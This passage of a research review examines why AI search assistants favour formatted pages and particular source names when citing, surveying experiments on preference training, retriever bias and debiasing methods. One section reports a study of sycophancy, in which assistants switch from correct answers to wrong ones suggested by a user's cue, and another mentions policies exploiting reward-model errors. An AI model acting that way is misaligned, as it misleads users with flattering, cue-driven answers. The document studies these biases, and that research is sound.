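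Dai and colleagues call this political bias, but that may be only part of the explanation. GPT-4o could identify an outlet's leaning from its name 99.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% from the text alone, so it could have used politics to choose. But the outlets may also have differed in their reputation for accuracy, which the left and right labels don't measure. Swapping names changes both the leaning and the reputation attached to an article. Matching outlets on accuracy ratings could separate their effects.

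### Institutions, individuals and human authors

*Whose Facts Win?* used invented source names to avoid the influence of real outlets' reputations. The researchers gave 13 open models two tables about a fictional entity that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's profession. One table might be attributed to a civil registry and the other to a social media account. The researchers measured how much the attribution changed the probability each model gave each answer, compared with the same tables without sources.

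Models generally trusted government sources most, then newspapers, and individuals and social media accounts least. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, but these results measure which sources models believe rather than which they cite.

Repetition could reverse the models' ranking of sources. When the social media table appeared twice under the same account, models favoured it over the government table, although the second copy added no evidence. When a single table named two accounts that agreed, the models still mostly followed the government source. Repeating the text therefore mattered more than naming a second account that agreed. On the web, where sites often copy each other, this could be a larger problem than a preference for any particular publisher.

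A label can matter even when it doesn't name anyone. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that documents came from either a human or a language model. For each question, one retrieved document contained the answer. Precision was the share of an answer's citations that pointed to that document. Recall was the share of answers that cited it, which is the same as citation incidence.

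The cleanest version of the test changed only the documents' labels. With human-written documents from a set of real Google questions, GPT-4 cited the relevant document 74.0% of the time when it was labelled "human" and the others "LLM", and 70.6% of the time when the labels were reversed. For Llama 3, the figures were 77.6% and 69.6%. All three models favoured the human label, even when a language model had rewritten every document. Overall, adding authorship information changed citation quality by 3% to 18%.

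These are old models, and a 2026 assistant may treat such a label differently. The result also complicates the common claim that language models favour text written by language models, because they might favour its style but rely on it less when it is explicitly labelled.

### When a name is fair evidence

A source's name can help an assistant judge reliability when the page's text doesn't. If two pages give different doses for a medicine and neither shows its evidence, it's reasonable for an assistant, like a person, to prefer the one from a national health service. An assistant that ignored names could cite more unreliable pages, which is why Dai and colleagues don't recommend removing names.

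A source's name has to be relevant to the question to influence the model's choice. Khan and colleagues found that models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but only 19% for computer vision papers, and chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. These preferences look sensible, but it's harder to defend favouring accounts with fewer followers, as some of the models did, or treating an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gives its age or its founding year.

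A source's name is also better evidence when the page lacks important information. Song and colleagues saw agents justify choosing a product without a listed price by saying that the store usually has low prices. That might be a fair guess about a discount store, but the agent could look up the price instead. If the text shows that one hotel has the requested pool and the other doesn't, the booking website's reputation shouldn't outweigh the pool.

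Even a sensible ranking of sources has exceptions. *Whose Facts Win?* cites a 1951 study in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. A rule that ranks institutions above individuals would have wrongly favored *Pravda*. The paper concludes that no ranking is perfect for every context. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences they found are desirable.

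A model also has to identify who really published a page. In Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its X handle. Someone could exploit this by using a name that resembles a trusted one.

### How the effects compare in size

The effects below are in percentage points, but they come from different tasks and models.

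| What changed | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prose to structured text (Selvam and Ghosh) | Answer cites the page | +4.5 (−1.4 to 10.4) |
| Lower to higher place (Selvam and Ghosh) | Answer cites the page | +7.9 (1.1 to 14.9), then 0.0 (−5.4 to 5.4) |
| "Human" label moved to the relevant document (Abolghasemi and colleagues) | Answer cites that document | +3.4 to +14.8 |
| Avoided to preferred website, academic papers (Song and colleagues) | Agent chooses the paper | +8.8 to +21.4 |
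| Avoided to preferred website, shopping (Song and colleagues) | Agent chooses the product | +19.2 to +64.7 |

The comparison between formatting and order is the most reliable, because three experiments each tested both cues, or something close to them, on the same outcome. Order had a much larger effect than formatting in the two-page contests and a clearly larger effect than rewriting in the tests by Puerto and colleagues, but both measured how early a citation appears. The replayed searches measured whether an answer cites a page at all, and they give no good reason to think that order matters more than structure, since either effect could be zero or several points.

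Names probably matter more than formatting when an agent picks one product over another. The evidence is weaker for citations, because no experiment has changed both names and formatting on the same pages, and the smallest effects of names overlap with the plausible range for formatting. Song and colleagues also made the agent choose between two items, which usually makes a weak preference look stronger, while GPT-5.4 could cite both pages in a pair.

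## Is preference training the cause?

To show that preference training makes assistants favour formatted pages, a researcher has to change the preference data and check whether the model's choice of sources changes too. Song and colleagues did this with shop names. No one seems to have published a similar experiment on formatting, so the argument that preference training is the cause depends on how far the result for shop names applies to formatting and how plausible the other explanations are.

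### A preference for shops that don't exist

In the agents' real searches, websites whose items met users' requirements well also tended to have higher preference scores. Song and colleagues suspected that if one shop's products keep winning during training because they are better, a model may learn to favour the shop's name without checking the products.

To test this, they invented three pairs of shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, that no model could have known beforehand. They took real products found for shopping requests and replaced each original shop's name with an invented one. In every training example, the chosen answer picked the product that better met the request, whichever shop sold it. The training sets differed only in how often the better product carried the name of one shop, the target.

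The researchers trained three open models of 8 or 9 billion parameters with DPO on 5,000 examples, then asked them to choose between products that met the request equally well.

| Training examples in which the better product carried the target's name | How often the models chose the target between equal products |
|---|---|
| No training | about 50% |
| 50% | about 50% |
| 80% | 70.1% to 75.1% |
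| 20% | 24.5% to 28.5% |

DPO rewards whatever helps the model tell chosen answers from rejected ones, and a name is easier to use than a comparison of colours, sizes and prices. In the skewed sets, going by the name is usually right when the model can't tell which product is better, so training strengthens that habit. A model that always recognised the better product would gain nothing from using the name. The models learned no preference from the balanced set, where the name predicted nothing, so the preference came from the skew in the data rather than from DPO itself.

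Training also increased the models' preference for a real shop, Amazon. Before training, the models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally good. After training in which Amazon had the better product in 80% of the examples, they chose it 78% to 83% of the time.

This experiment tested shop names, so extending its result to formatting is an inference. The mechanism should carry over, because DPO treats a shop's name and a bullet point the same way. Bullets are about as easy to detect as names, and they also accompany winning answers, although less often than the names did in the 80% set.

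I'm less sure that a preference for bulleted answers would carry over to the web pages a model reads. Song and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same task, choosing between products, so their experiment doesn't test this.

Training on search tasks would be a closer match. Suppose raters prefer answers based on better sources, and those sources tend to have clear headings because careful publishers also edit their pages well. An assistant could then learn to judge quality by headings, just as the models used the shop's name. It isn't public whether the search training of ChatGPT or Claude has such a skew.

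### When DPO learns from raters who like Markdown

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) reports the closest test involving formatting, although it measured how models write and score answers, not which sources they choose. The test used MultiPref, a collection of 30,847 judgments by 227 people. When only one of two answers contained Markdown, people chose it about 73% of the time. They chose much longer answers about as often.

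The researchers used DPO to train a very small Qwen model and Llama 3.1 8B on these judgments. The Markdown figures below are adjusted for length.

| Model | Outcome | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5B | Answers with Markdown | 58.3% | 61.8% (±5.3) |
| Qwen, 0.5B | Average length in tokens | 289 | 385 (±4) |
| Llama, 8B | Answers with Markdown | 56.0% | 56.7% (±3.4) |
| Llama, 8B | Average length in tokens | 310 | 378 (±5) |

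The answers got much longer, but the share with Markdown hardly changed. One likely reason is that the researchers had first fine-tuned both models on the answers most raters chose, so the models had probably learned much of the raters' preference for Markdown before DPO began.

However, DPO did change how the models scored answers. In new pairs, the scores predicted people's choices about seven percentage points more accurately when only one answer had Markdown than when both or neither did. Ferrara and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the models had learned the raters' preference for Markdown.

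So a model can learn to score formatted answers higher without formatting its own answers more. Counting the bullets in an assistant's answers could therefore miss a preference that affects its choice of sources. But these models were scoring answers, and nobody checked whether they also favoured formatted web pages.

The researchers got a much larger effect when they planted a bias themselves. They ended every answer with a first name and simulated raters who favoured some names. Before DPO, the small model signed with a woman's name half the time, and afterwards 96% of the time. DPO can amplify a preference in this way because of how it converts scores into probabilities. If a feature adds c to an answer's score, a fully trained model's odds of using it become

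$$\frac{\pi(\text{with})}{\pi(\text{without})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{with})}{\pi_0(\text{without})} \times e^{c/\eta}$$

where π₀ is the starting model and η is the constant from the DPO formula in the second section. With c = 0.1, raters choose the feature only 52.5% of the time. With η also at 0.1, the model's use of it would rise from 50% to 73%. Real training usually stops short of this limit.

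The raters' preference for Markdown was about as strong as the planted preference for invented shop names, but only the names came to dominate the answers. Perhaps the names were unrelated to the rest of the answer, while Markdown tends to come with length and detail, so training could have reinforced those instead. If so, the result for shop names may also overstate what would happen with formatting.

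### At which stage do biases appear?

Between pretraining and preference training, developers usually do supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Comparing checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from each stage can show when a bias appears. Researchers have done this for several biases, with different results, but apparently not for formatting and citations.

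One result fits the idea that preference training can affect more than the assistant's answers. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested for a lean towards harmless options in text outside those answers, such as the user's side of a conversation. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, an open model with published checkpoints, this lean stayed flat through SFT and then jumped at DPO.

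A sister model went through the same training stages but never developed it. Its DPO data compared strong and weak reasoning, while the first model's data compared chat answers. The content of the preference data seems to matter more than whether a model goes through DPO. If formatting works similarly, chat comparisons in which raters favour bullets could affect how a model treats bullets elsewhere.

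In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how misleading cues change answers to multiple-choice questions. A cue might be a user's guess, an irrelevant fact or a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. They counted how often a model that answered correctly without the cue switched to the wrong answer the cue suggested.

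In four of five model families, the pretrained model switched on fewer than 4% as many questions as the finished assistant did. The raw counts may exaggerate the contrast, since a pretrained model probably answers fewer questions correctly to begin with. For OLMo 2 7B, the researchers also measured the switching rate among questions the model knew. It rose from 5.3% before SFT to 57.7% after. That was the largest change between any two stages, and it happened before any preference training.

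The fifth family, Qwen 2.5, was an exception. Its pretrained model switched on 5,580 questions and its finished assistant on about 3,680. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers had used earlier finished assistants to filter pretraining data and write some of it, which may have passed on the assistants' habits. If so, a bias in a pretrained model might still have started in an older model's preference training. As assistants write more of the web, it will get harder to separate the effects of pretraining from those of preference training.

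In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) found that pretraining was the main influence on models' cognitive biases. They swapped the fine-tuning data of two models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, and trained each combination three times. They measured 32 biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so neither grouping separates the models cleanly.

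T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture, so the comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining. But the researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which are more alike. None of these comparisons involved preference training or formatting.

These results may conflict less than their titles suggest. In one test, Itzhak and colleagues measured how much a conclusion's believability affects models' judgments of logic. Both pretrained models scored close to zero. After each model's original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32. Most of the retrained versions kept the sign of their original model's score, even when fine-tuned on the other model's data. So a bias can be almost undetectable before fine-tuning and still depend on what the model learned earlier. The same could be true of a formatting bias that appeared only after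 preference training.

### Familiar text and easy text

Liu and colleagues suggest in *Format as a Prior* that preferences between formats come from pretraining. The best argument for this is that, in their results, models mostly favored plain text over tables and infoboxes, and plain text is presumably the most common format in pretraining data. If a preference for formatted answers had driven the choice, the models should have favored the structured sources more often.

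The researchers' evidence that the preference comes from pretraining is thin. They adjusted attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input affects the output, in three models so that both sources received the same total. The models then acknowledged both claims more often, but when they took a side, they still favoured the same formats. The researchers conclude that this preference lies deeper than attention and probably dates from pretraining. But a preference learned from raters could also survive this adjustment, and they didn't compare checkpoints from before and after preference training.

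Another possibility is that good formatting makes facts easier to find. A heading such as "Free entry" labels the lines below it, and a short bullet can match a claim almost word for word. An assistant with no preference for formatting could therefore use and cite the bulleted page more. I find this explanation at least as plausible as preference training for Selvam and Ghosh's replayed searches. About half of the extra citation markers were on sentences that used other content from the target page, which I would expect if structure made that content easier to find.

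*Not as Sweet by Another Name* shows that format can change what a model gets from a document. The researchers ran four AI document-processing systems 48,000 times on the same content in different file formats. Decisions differed between formats in 41.33% of cases. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the systems often made different decisions when run again on the same file.

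In one case, a system based on GPT-4o had to decide which of two patients should get priority. Given their records in a plain text file, it identified a leg fracture and correctly decided that neither patient was more urgent. When it received the same records as a CSV table, it focused on the patients' jobs and gave one patient priority.

So the more structured file was harder to use correctly. However, CSV files are a poor stand-in for headings and bullets, and the systems' own conversion software may have caused some of the difficulty. The study supports the general claim that layout affects extraction, but not that structure always helps. Ross and colleagues found that rewriting pages hardly changed accuracy as long as the answer was still there, which also suggests that the benefit of structure for simple facts is small.

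### What the search engine has already learned

The retriever, the software that finds pages for the assistant, can have its own biases, which affect what the assistant reads. Many modern retrievers turn questions and passages into lists of numbers and look for close matches. Developers often train them on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions with relevant passages marked.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections containing both human-written passages and versions rewritten by a language model. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured the machine-written versions on all 14 collections, though not every difference was statistically significant. The other eight had mixed preferences.

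They then trained three of those eight on MS MARCO. Before this training, one of the three, SimCSE, favoured human-written text on 13 of the 14 collections. Afterwards, it favoured machine-written text on 13 and showed no preference on the remaining one. Since the researchers compared the same retriever before and after, this is good evidence that the training caused the change.

In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) found that the direction of the bias depends on the training data. They trained the retriever Contriever in several ways and tested it on the same questions. The table shows how often it ranked each version of the right passage first.

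| Training data | Human-written version first | Machine-written version first |
|---|---|---|
| No relevance labels | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Similar questions, human-written passages | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Similar questions, machine-written passages | 22.1% | 36.7% |

It isn't clear what the retrievers respond to. In MS MARCO, the relevant passages have more predictable wording than the rest, as machine-written text does. Huang and colleagues therefore think retrievers learn such surface features as shortcuts. But predictability barely correlated with the retrievers' scores (at most 0.033). Xion and Nejdl measured predictability using the retriever's own network, and the more predictable version got the higher score only about half the time. Formatting could be one of the features that matter, but neither study tested it.

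Retriever bias could explain some correlations in live search. If retrievers favour text that looks machine-written, and such text has more headings and lists, assistants will cite formatted pages more often because they receive more of them. Retriever bias can't explain the extra markers in the replayed searches or any of the results in the two-page contests, because the researchers had already fixed which pages the model would read.

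### Text like the model's own

An assistant that writes in bullets may favour bulleted pages because they resemble its own writing. LLM judges tend to favour their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested whether shared training reduces this self-preference by fine-tuning a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same roughly 200,000 conversations. The preference shrank but didn't disappear, and the researchers suggest that the rest may come from pretraining. The drop makes sense if self-preference depends partly on style, since two models trained on the same conversations will write more alike.

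Self-preference can also depend on the name a model is given. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) assigned models an identity and found that they favoured job candidates and technologies associated with it. Telling the models to be neutral rarely reduced this bias much. The bias is closer to the source preferences in the previous section than to a formatting preference.

This idea hasn't been tested for citations. In the replayed searches, Grok wrote both versions of each page and GPT-5.4 chose what to cite, so GPT-5.4 wasn't recognising its own text. But the structured version may still have looked more like something GPT-5.4 would write.

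Self-preference also doesn't rule out preference training as a cause. If raters' choices taught the assistant to write in bullets, and it then favours pages that look like its own answers, preference training is still the original cause. Self-preference would then be the missing step between how a model writes and how it treats sources.

### An experiment that could settle it

The decisive experiment would change only the formatting in the preference data and then measure which pages the model cites. Part of this has been done. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes an extra round of DPO for the Ling models, using pairs with identical reasoning and different formatting. This reduced formatting errors in the answers, but the paper doesn't report its effect on the choice of sources.

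A research group could run the full experiment with open models:

1. Take checkpoints from every stage of one model. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) did this with Tülu 3.1, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B and has separate SFT and DPO stages.
2. Build pairs of answers in which the better answer always wins. Give it Markdown, and its rival plain text, in 50%, 80% or 20% of the pairs, with the formatting reversed in the rest. *SteerRM* offers a way to do this, since its researchers had a model write a Markdown answer and then remove only the markup, without rewording anything.
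3. Train three copies of the same SFT checkpoint, one on each mix. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) balanced the data at earlier stages so that models usually reached the final stage without a strong preference, and the same precaution would help here.
4. Give every checkpoint and every trained copy identical frozen transcripts of searches, with one page in either prose or structured form and the pages in both orders.

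The answers in the second step shouldn't mention web pages. Otherwise the experiment would repeat the weakness of the shop test, where training and testing used the same task. A separate version could include sources, to test whether training on search tasks has a stronger effect.

Pretrained models often ignore instructions to cite, so counting their citations would mostly measure obedience. A better method is to give every model the same sentence, stop just before the citation marker, and compare the probabilities it gives to the target page and its competitor. The effect of formatting is then

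$$E = \ln\frac{P(\text{target} \mid \text{structured})}{P(\text{competitor} \mid \text{structured})} - \ln\frac{P(\text{target} \mid \text{prose})}{P(\text{competitor} \mid \text{prose})}$$

A value of zero means no effect, and 0.69 means that structure doubles the target's odds against its competitor. The trained copies should also write complete answers, so that the researchers can record whether each source is cited, how many times, and which is cited first.

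| Explanation | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Preference training | E is higher after the 80% mix than after the 50% mix, and lower after the 20% mix |
| Imitating example answers | E first rises at SFT and is about the same after all three mixes |
| Pretraining or ease of reading | E is already positive in the pretrained model and is about the same after all three mixes |
| Similarity to the model's own writing | E rises and falls with the amount of Markdown the model writes |

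Every model reads the same pages, so the retriever can't explain differences between models. To separate familiarity from ease of reading, the researchers could add a format that is clear but rare on the web, such as plain labels in an invented notation. If this format helped a page get cited as much as ordinary headings did, familiarity would be an unlikely explanation. More than one explanation could be partly right, in which case E would be positive from the start and still change with the preference data.

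The test would need several hundred facts, because Selvam and Ghosh's data imply that about 320 are needed to detect a gain of 4.5 percentage points in incidence. It would also need several training runs per mix, because when Itzhak and colleagues repeated the same training with different random seeds, some biases were strong in one run and near zero in another.

A university group could do all of this with 8-billion-parameter models. The result might not hold for ChatGPT or Claude, whose training data and intermediate checkpoints aren't public, but OpenAI and Anthropic could run the same test internally.

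## What reduces the bias?

Several remedies make models less sensitive to formatting or source names, but no one seems to have tested whether any of them stops an assistant from citing formatted pages more often. Researchers have mostly measured their effects on other tasks:

| Remedy | What researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Correcting the reward model | Which of two answers it scores higher |
| Balancing the preference data | Which product a model chooses |
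| Putting all sources in one format | Whether an answer acknowledges both sides of a contradiction |
| Balancing attention | The same, and which side the answer takes |
| Hiding source names | Citations of news outlets; choices of products, accommodation, papers and news articles |
| Changing the prompt | Choices of products and news articles |
| Telling a judge about style | Scores for research ideas |

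Only one of these tests measured citations. In it, Dai and colleagues hid the names of news outlets, which reduced a preference for certain outlets, not a formatting bias.

### Correcting the reward model

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to give each answer two scores, one for quality (r^A) and one for format (r^D). The sum of the two had to predict which answer raters chose. An extra term in the training objective kept the scores apart:

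$$\mathcal{L}_C = |\rho(r^A, n)| - \rho(r^D, n)$$

Here n is the amount of bold text or the number of list items in each answer, and ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. Minimising this term pushes the quality score's correlation with formatting towards zero and the format score's correlation towards one. The format score then takes the credit for bullets, and the developer discards it. (The paper says in one place that it keeps the format score, presumably by mistake.)

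Zhang and colleagues compared this method with deleting every pair of answers that contained the formatting. The last four columns give accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of test comparisons.

| Training | Bold version wins | List version wins | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Separate format score | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |
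| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |

Both methods nearly removed the preference in matched pairs, but deletion threw away 57% of the training data and made the reward model less accurate. The separate score barely reduced performance on this benchmark. But the researchers had removed the test pairs in which only one answer had bold text or a list, so the benchmark can't show what is lost when formatting does make an answer better.

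Counterfactual data augmentation adds training pairs that contradict the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. After training on these pairs, the reward model's average disagreement with people across five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and its overall accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points.

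Disagreement over lists rose because the reward models had already favoured lists about as often as people did. The method trains a reward model to penalise a feature whether or not the model overvalued it, so developers should measure people's preferences first. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates the search for features to correct, then adds them to rejected answers in much the same way.

*SteerRM* corrects a reward model without retraining it. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and remove the markup from a copy of each. They found the ten parts of the reward model's internal activity that responded most strongly and consistently to the markup, and set them to zero whenever the model scored an answer.

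Across six reward models on RM-Bench, the correction raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points when the bad answer had the more elaborate style. It lowered accuracy by 5.1 points when the good answer did, and by 1.0 point when the styles matched. The 5.1-point drop isn't necessarily bad, because the reward models may have got some of those comparisons right only by favouring the formatting. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the six, the accuracy gap between the easy and hard comparisons shrank from 41.6 points to 27.4. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to length, which the correction didn't target.

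The correction can also remove too much. When the researchers used the parts they had found in Skywork's reward model to correct another reward model, Tulu, Tulu's accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but its accuracy when styles matched fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. They suggest that Tulu had used some of the removed signals to judge clarity or structure.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) cites work showing that averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the exploitation of their errors but doesn't eliminate it, because the models often make the same errors.

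### Balancing the preference data

DPO can create a preference for a shop whose name often accompanies the better product, but it can also remove such a preference. Song and colleagues trained three models that initially chose Amazon over equally good rivals 54% to 63% of the time. After DPO on examples in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, the models chose it 49.7% to 51.9% of the time.

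Reversing the skew overcorrected the bias. When Amazon had the better product in only 20% of the examples, the models chose Amazon 17.7% to 25.3% of the time. Balanced data is safer because a developer doesn't need to guess how strong the existing preference is.

In principle, the same approach should work for formatting, with bullets in the better answer half the time and in the worse answer the other half. But judging which answer is better is harder than in the shopping data, where a product either met a requirement or didn't. For most questions, developers rely on raters, whose choices may already reflect a preference for bullets. Balanced data could also teach a model to ignore formatting where it helps, such as numbered steps in a recipe.

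### Changing what the model reads

An assistant can't favour formatted pages if it receives every page in the same format. Extraction software already determines which headings and lists reach the model, so Selvam and Ghosh recommend auditing it. An operator could have it remove heading and list markers from every page. This would take little work, but it might not change citations much. In Selvam and Ghosh's replayed searches, adding list markers alone had no reliable effect, so the extra citations for structured pages may have come from wording or order, which removing markers would not change.

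*Format as a Prior* recommends putting sources that may conflict into the same format. When two contradictory sources shared a format (tables, infoboxes or knowledge graphs), models acknowledged both claims in 28% to 53% of answers. When the formats differed, the range was 3% to 24%. This suggests that converting sources to one format would make assistants report more disagreements, although Liu and colleagues didn't test this on ordinary web pages.

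Conversion by a language model also introduces errors. In a manual check, 98.7% of conversions were factually accurate. At that accuracy, and if errors were independent, an assistant that converted twelve pages would have about a 15% chance of introducing an error in at least one. Long web pages are probably harder to convert than the short passages in that check.

Liu and colleagues also recommend repairing broken markup, which takes little effort and could keep models from rejecting useful content. They report that damaged markup sharply reduces models' preference for structured sources, although the decline in the raw counts described earlier was fairly small.

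Shuffling the search results would stop the same publishers from always benefiting from the top position, but it wouldn't remove the position effect from any single answer, since some page still has to come first. Running the model on every rotation of the list, as Song and colleagues did, would balance position exactly, but ten results would require ten runs, which is expensive in a product. Either method may help little, because the replayed searches showed no clear effect of order on whether an answer cites a page.

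There is better evidence for hiding source names, which weakened source preferences in both news citations and agents' searches. An operator would have to hide the web address too, because it accounted for most of the effect in the searches. The assistant could still cite a page by a short code, as in the archived searches, and software could turn the code into a link afterwards.

### What is lost when formatting or names are removed

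A table's layout can carry information that its words don't. For example, a page might list the prices of two phone plans in two countries. If the extraction software keeps the numbers but drops the rows and columns, the model may receive "Basic 20 30 Plus 35 45", which doesn't show which country each price applies to. Writing each cell as a sentence keeps the meaning but makes the page longer.

Plain text isn't automatically the fairest format, and sometimes a different structure is better than none. In an example from Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B read a doctor's notes alongside a table of test results and made the wrong diagnosis because it gave too much weight to the notes. When the same results were in a knowledge graph, the model noticed the high blood sugar and got the diagnosis right. This is only one example.

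Removing source names has a similar drawback, because a name can be good evidence of reliability when the text gives none. Khan and colleagues accept that source preferences can help users find high-quality sources. One untested compromise would be to hide names while the assistant extracts facts from the pages, and to reveal them only if the facts conflict and the assistant needs to consider reputation.

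### Balancing attention

In three open models, Liu and colleagues found that a larger gap in attention between two contradictory sources went with fewer answers acknowledging both. They then forced the totals to be equal. If aⱼ is the attention on word piece j, and I₁ and I₂ are the word pieces in the two sources, the totals are

$$m_1 = \sum_{j \in I_1} a_j, \qquad m_2 = \sum_{j \in I_2} a_j$$

and the adjusted attention, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is

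$$a'_j = \begin{cases} \dfrac{m_1 + m_2}{2m_1}\, a_j & j \in I_1 \\[2ex] \dfrac{m_1 + m_2}{2m_2}\, a_j & j \in I_2 \\[2ex] a_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the first source had 0.3 of the attention and the second had 0.1, each would end up with 0.2. Within each source, the most important words would stay the most important.

The models then acknowledged both claims more often (p ≈ 0.016), but the formats they sided with hardly changed. This is consistent with the paper's finding that, in 82% of one-sided answers, the model had sided with the source that received less attention. Attention seems to affect whether a model takes account of a source, but not whether it sides with it.

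The adjustment needs access to the model's internals, so only the developer could use it in ChatGPT or Claude. It would also be hard to apply to a normal search, because giving twelve pages equal attention would increase the influence of irrelevant ones, which the assistant is right to mostly ignore.

### Changing the prompt

Telling a model to ignore sources doesn't seem to work. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any news source when choosing between articles. The instruction did little to reduce the models' preference for left-leaning and centrist articles, and sometimes increased it.

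Song and colleagues tried more specific changes. When a product's price was missing, agents tended to assume that their preferred shop was cheap. The researchers gave five models pairs of equally suitable products, one from a preferred shop and one from an avoided shop, and tested three changes separately:

- adding the same price to both products
- telling the model that the source's web address has nothing to do with the price
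- telling the model that the avoided shop usually has low prices

The table shows how often each model chose the preferred shop's product, first without any change and then with each one.

| Model | No change | Same price added | "Address is irrelevant" | "Avoided shop is cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
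| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Only the general instruction failed. But the third change works by adding an opposite assumption, which may be false, and the developer has to know which shop the model avoids. Adding the price is more honest, but it isn't possible when no one has published it. Even with the change that worked best for it, each model still chose the preferred shop more than half the time.

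Models respond better to instructions about what to look for. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price, it chose the cheapest seller 70.0% of the time, up from 48.4%. So for citations, "cite the page that supports the claim most directly" may work better than "ignore formatting", though no one seems to have compared the two instructions.

### Better evaluation

Developers have less reason to train models to over-format if rankings stop rewarding it. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight assistants with an ordinary reward model and again with a corrected one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first, and Llama 3 70B fell from second to fifth. The study had no independent measure of quality, so it can't show that the new ranking is more accurate. In the French chatbot votes discussed earlier, correcting for formatting didn't bring the ranking closer to the results of ability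 tests.

Telling a judge model to watch for style has mixed results. Ji and colleagues found that with this instruction, Qwen3.5-27B picked the stronger research idea in 76% of comparisons, up from 51%, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 48%, down from 76%. They then trained a small model to give the judge a description of each idea's style, including how far that style departed from neutral writing, and a warning not to reward it.

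With the small model's help, four general-purpose judges recognised the stronger idea 75.9% of the time on average, up from 50.4%. They preferred a strong plain idea to a weak persuasive one 89.9% of the time, up from 55.4%. But their sensitivity to style fell only slightly, from 0.566 to 0.501, so the judges mainly got better at recognising substance. The small model may have learned to spot the kinds of flaws the researchers planted, in which case it would help less with real ideas.

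A judge can check each claim by copying out the exact passage from the cited page that supports it, as Selvam and Ghosh's evaluator did. When a person reviewed 254 of the evaluator's judgments, 94.9% of the passages supported the claim at least partly. If developers rewarded only citations that pass this check, an assistant would gain less from citing a well-formatted page that doesn't support the claim.

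But this check can't detect a preference between two pages that both support the claim, because either citation passes. To find that bias, an evaluator has to change one page's formatting and see whether the citations change, both before and after applying a remedy. Each version needs several answers, because citations vary even when the input stays the same.
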